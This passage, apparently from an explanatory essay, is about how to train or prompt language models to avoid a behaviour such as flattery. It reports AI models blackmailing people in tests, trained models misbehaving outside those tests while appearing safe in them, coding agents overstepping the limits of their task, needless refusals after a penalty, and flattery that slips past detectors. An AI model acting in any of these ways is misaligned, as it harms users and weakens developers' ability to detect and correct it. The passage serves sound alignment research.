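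Another dataset worked as well with only 3 million tokens, although it looked much less like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which an assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. A large set of stories and other documents about well-behaved AI systems also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

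More importantly, training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the test-like scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

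For a ban on flattery, this suggests training on conversations in which the assistant gives candid feedback and explains how the feedback helps the user. Some of these conversations should go beyond feedback on the user's work, such as one in which a user asks how to tell a friend that a business plan won't succeed. Fine-tuning on these conversations also gives the model good alternatives to flattery that it can sample during later reinforcement learning.

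The evidence is limited because Kutasov and colleagues compared different kinds of examples with each other, not with penalties, and didn't measure the variety of the answers. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other respects. Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though they report similar effects from the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific method of getting round a model's safeguards. A single overused phrase is probably narrow enough too.

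### Does naming the forbidden thing make it more likely?

A developer who can't retrain the model can put the prohibition in its prompt. People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more. Researchers have tested whether telling a language model "do not mention X" has a similar effect.

Naming the forbidden words usually helps. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list them and in 91.2% when it did. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, reached 97.4% when it could reason first and 72.2% when it couldn't.

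Candussio and colleagues tested how well another copy of Gemma could guess the word from each description. The right answer was among its ten most likely guesses for 11.3% of the descriptions written under the instruction, compared with 17.0% of those written while software blocked the forbidden words. They suggest that the instruction made the model too cautious, so its descriptions contained less information.

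An instruction not to use a word is less reliable when that word is the obvious answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that called for a one-word answer, such as one asking for the capital of France, and told it not to use the expected word. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

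Naming the word can also backfire. It raised the word's probability on 27% of the prompts that failed, meaning the model's most likely answer broke the rule, and on 13% of the rest. Backfiring was most common for words the model had been unlikely to use. Where the word's initial probability was below 20%, the instruction caused 62 of about 1,000 prompts to fail, and on those it raised the probability by 41 percentage points on average. Still, Rana concludes that most failures occur because the suppression is too weak. The test is also unusually hard, since a model that must answer in one word without using "Paris" has few good alternatives, while a chatbot told not to flatter has many.

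*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general rebound in nine open models. After "do not mention X", the forbidden word became more likely, especially when related text followed the instruction. But the paper's main measure compares the word's probability with its probability after a long stretch of filler text, so it mixes the effects of the prohibition and of having recently read the word. Most of the models were also small or old, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects by looking inside the models. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect there than one the prompt never mentioned, but generally harder than one the prompt mentioned without forbidding it.

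These results support naming behaviours that the model often shows and leaving out those it hardly ever shows. If a chatbot flatters users in 60% of its answers, a direct instruction not to flatter could prevent a lot of flattery. Adding a long list of forbidden compliments that the chatbot never uses would help little and could lead it to use some of them.

### Positive and negative wording

Prompt-writing guides often recommend saying what to do instead of what to avoid. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice with a rule that has an exact positive equivalent. Models were asked to answer in a given number of words, N, with the requirement worded in different ways. The figures are averages for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

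| Instruction | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |

The positive instruction did much better than two of the negative ones, but the double negative in the last row did just as well as the positive one. In another test, with nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end reduced compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, nearly as low as the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. So sentence structure may explain much of the apparent harm from negative wording, and a short, direct prohibition can work better than a roundabout positive instruction.

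*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower when a coding rule went against the model's usual way of writing code. It also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", because the second requires the model to suppress its first choice without naming an alternative.

Naming an alternative to the prohibited behaviour makes a model more predictable but can also make its behaviour less varied. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked models to play users with different attitudes to risk and found that these attitudes changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. Telling the model that the user had no colour preference left such shifts in 38% to 76% of test scenarios, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference reduced them to at most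 3.6%, but the model then chose the stated colour. Similarly, "start with the answer" would probably stop opening compliments more reliably than "don't compliment the user", but every answer would then start the same way. If variety matters, the prompt can describe several good ways to begin.

The alternative to a prohibited action also has to be something the model can do. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name that tests whether coding agents stay within the limits of their task. Guidelines alone made several kinds of misbehaviour worse. The paper attributes this to the guidelines asking for careful, precise changes while the agents still had only general-purpose tools. Its method combines the guidelines with tools for small, well-defined operations.

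Finally, a prohibition should say when it doesn't apply. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the Codex prompt forbids mentioning goblins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Without that exception, Codex might have avoided mentioning goblins even when helping a user program a game about them. A rule against flattery needs a similar exception for deserved praise.

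### Monitor the substitutes

After training, the developer can sort the new model's answers into the same categories and compare them with the survivors. Suppose the model now praises faulty work 1% of the time, ignores the mistake 24%, points it out 40% and declines to judge 35%. A monitor that counted only praise would report a success.

Based on the answers that escaped the penalty, we would expect 25% to ignore the mistake, so the scoring rule explains that problem and the developer should change the rule. We would expect only 10% to decline to judge, so the increase to 35% must come from training, perhaps because refusals share parameters across prompts. The remedy for these refusals is to reward useful feedback or return to an earlier checkpoint. Comparing the wording of the answers within each category would also reveal a new stock phrase.

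The choice of test prompts matters too. *DUET* (2026) describes a training method that uses three kinds of prompt for each prohibition. Some would normally lead the model to break the rule. Others are rewritten to look harmless but could still lead to a violation, so recognising keywords isn't enough. The rest are ordinary requests to which the rule doesn't apply, which show whether the model complies by refusing everything. For a rule against flattery, the prompts might come from a user who asks for praise, one who mentions having worked on a poem for months, and one who only wants the poem's spelling checked.

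Some of these prompts and at least one method of detecting flattery should stay out of training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases that resemble the tests makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. A chatbot trained against one flattery detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

### When a bare prohibition is enough

A prohibition needs less work if the reference model rarely breaks the rule. Removing the violations then barely changes the model's other answers, so the developer can use rejection sampling as the chatbot answers. Repeatedly penalising stored examples of such a rare behaviour would be worse because of the squeezing effect.

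A bare penalty can also work for a common behaviour if the model has many good alternatives and none is much more likely than the rest. The developer can check this by looking at the responses that aren't penalised. Training should still be no longer than necessary, because sampling noise can lead the model to favour one alternative over the others.

Losing variety is acceptable when the possible harm is grave. OpenAI's safe-completion policy still calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, such as blowing up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed. Whether the model has one way of refusing such a request or twenty matters little. A target rate is less suitable here, because even 99.9% compliance would allow 1,000 violations in a million such requests. A developer might therefore add a separate check on the model's output. Flattery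 does much less harm, and a chatbot that stopped commenting on users' work to avoid it would be less useful than one that occasionally praised too much.
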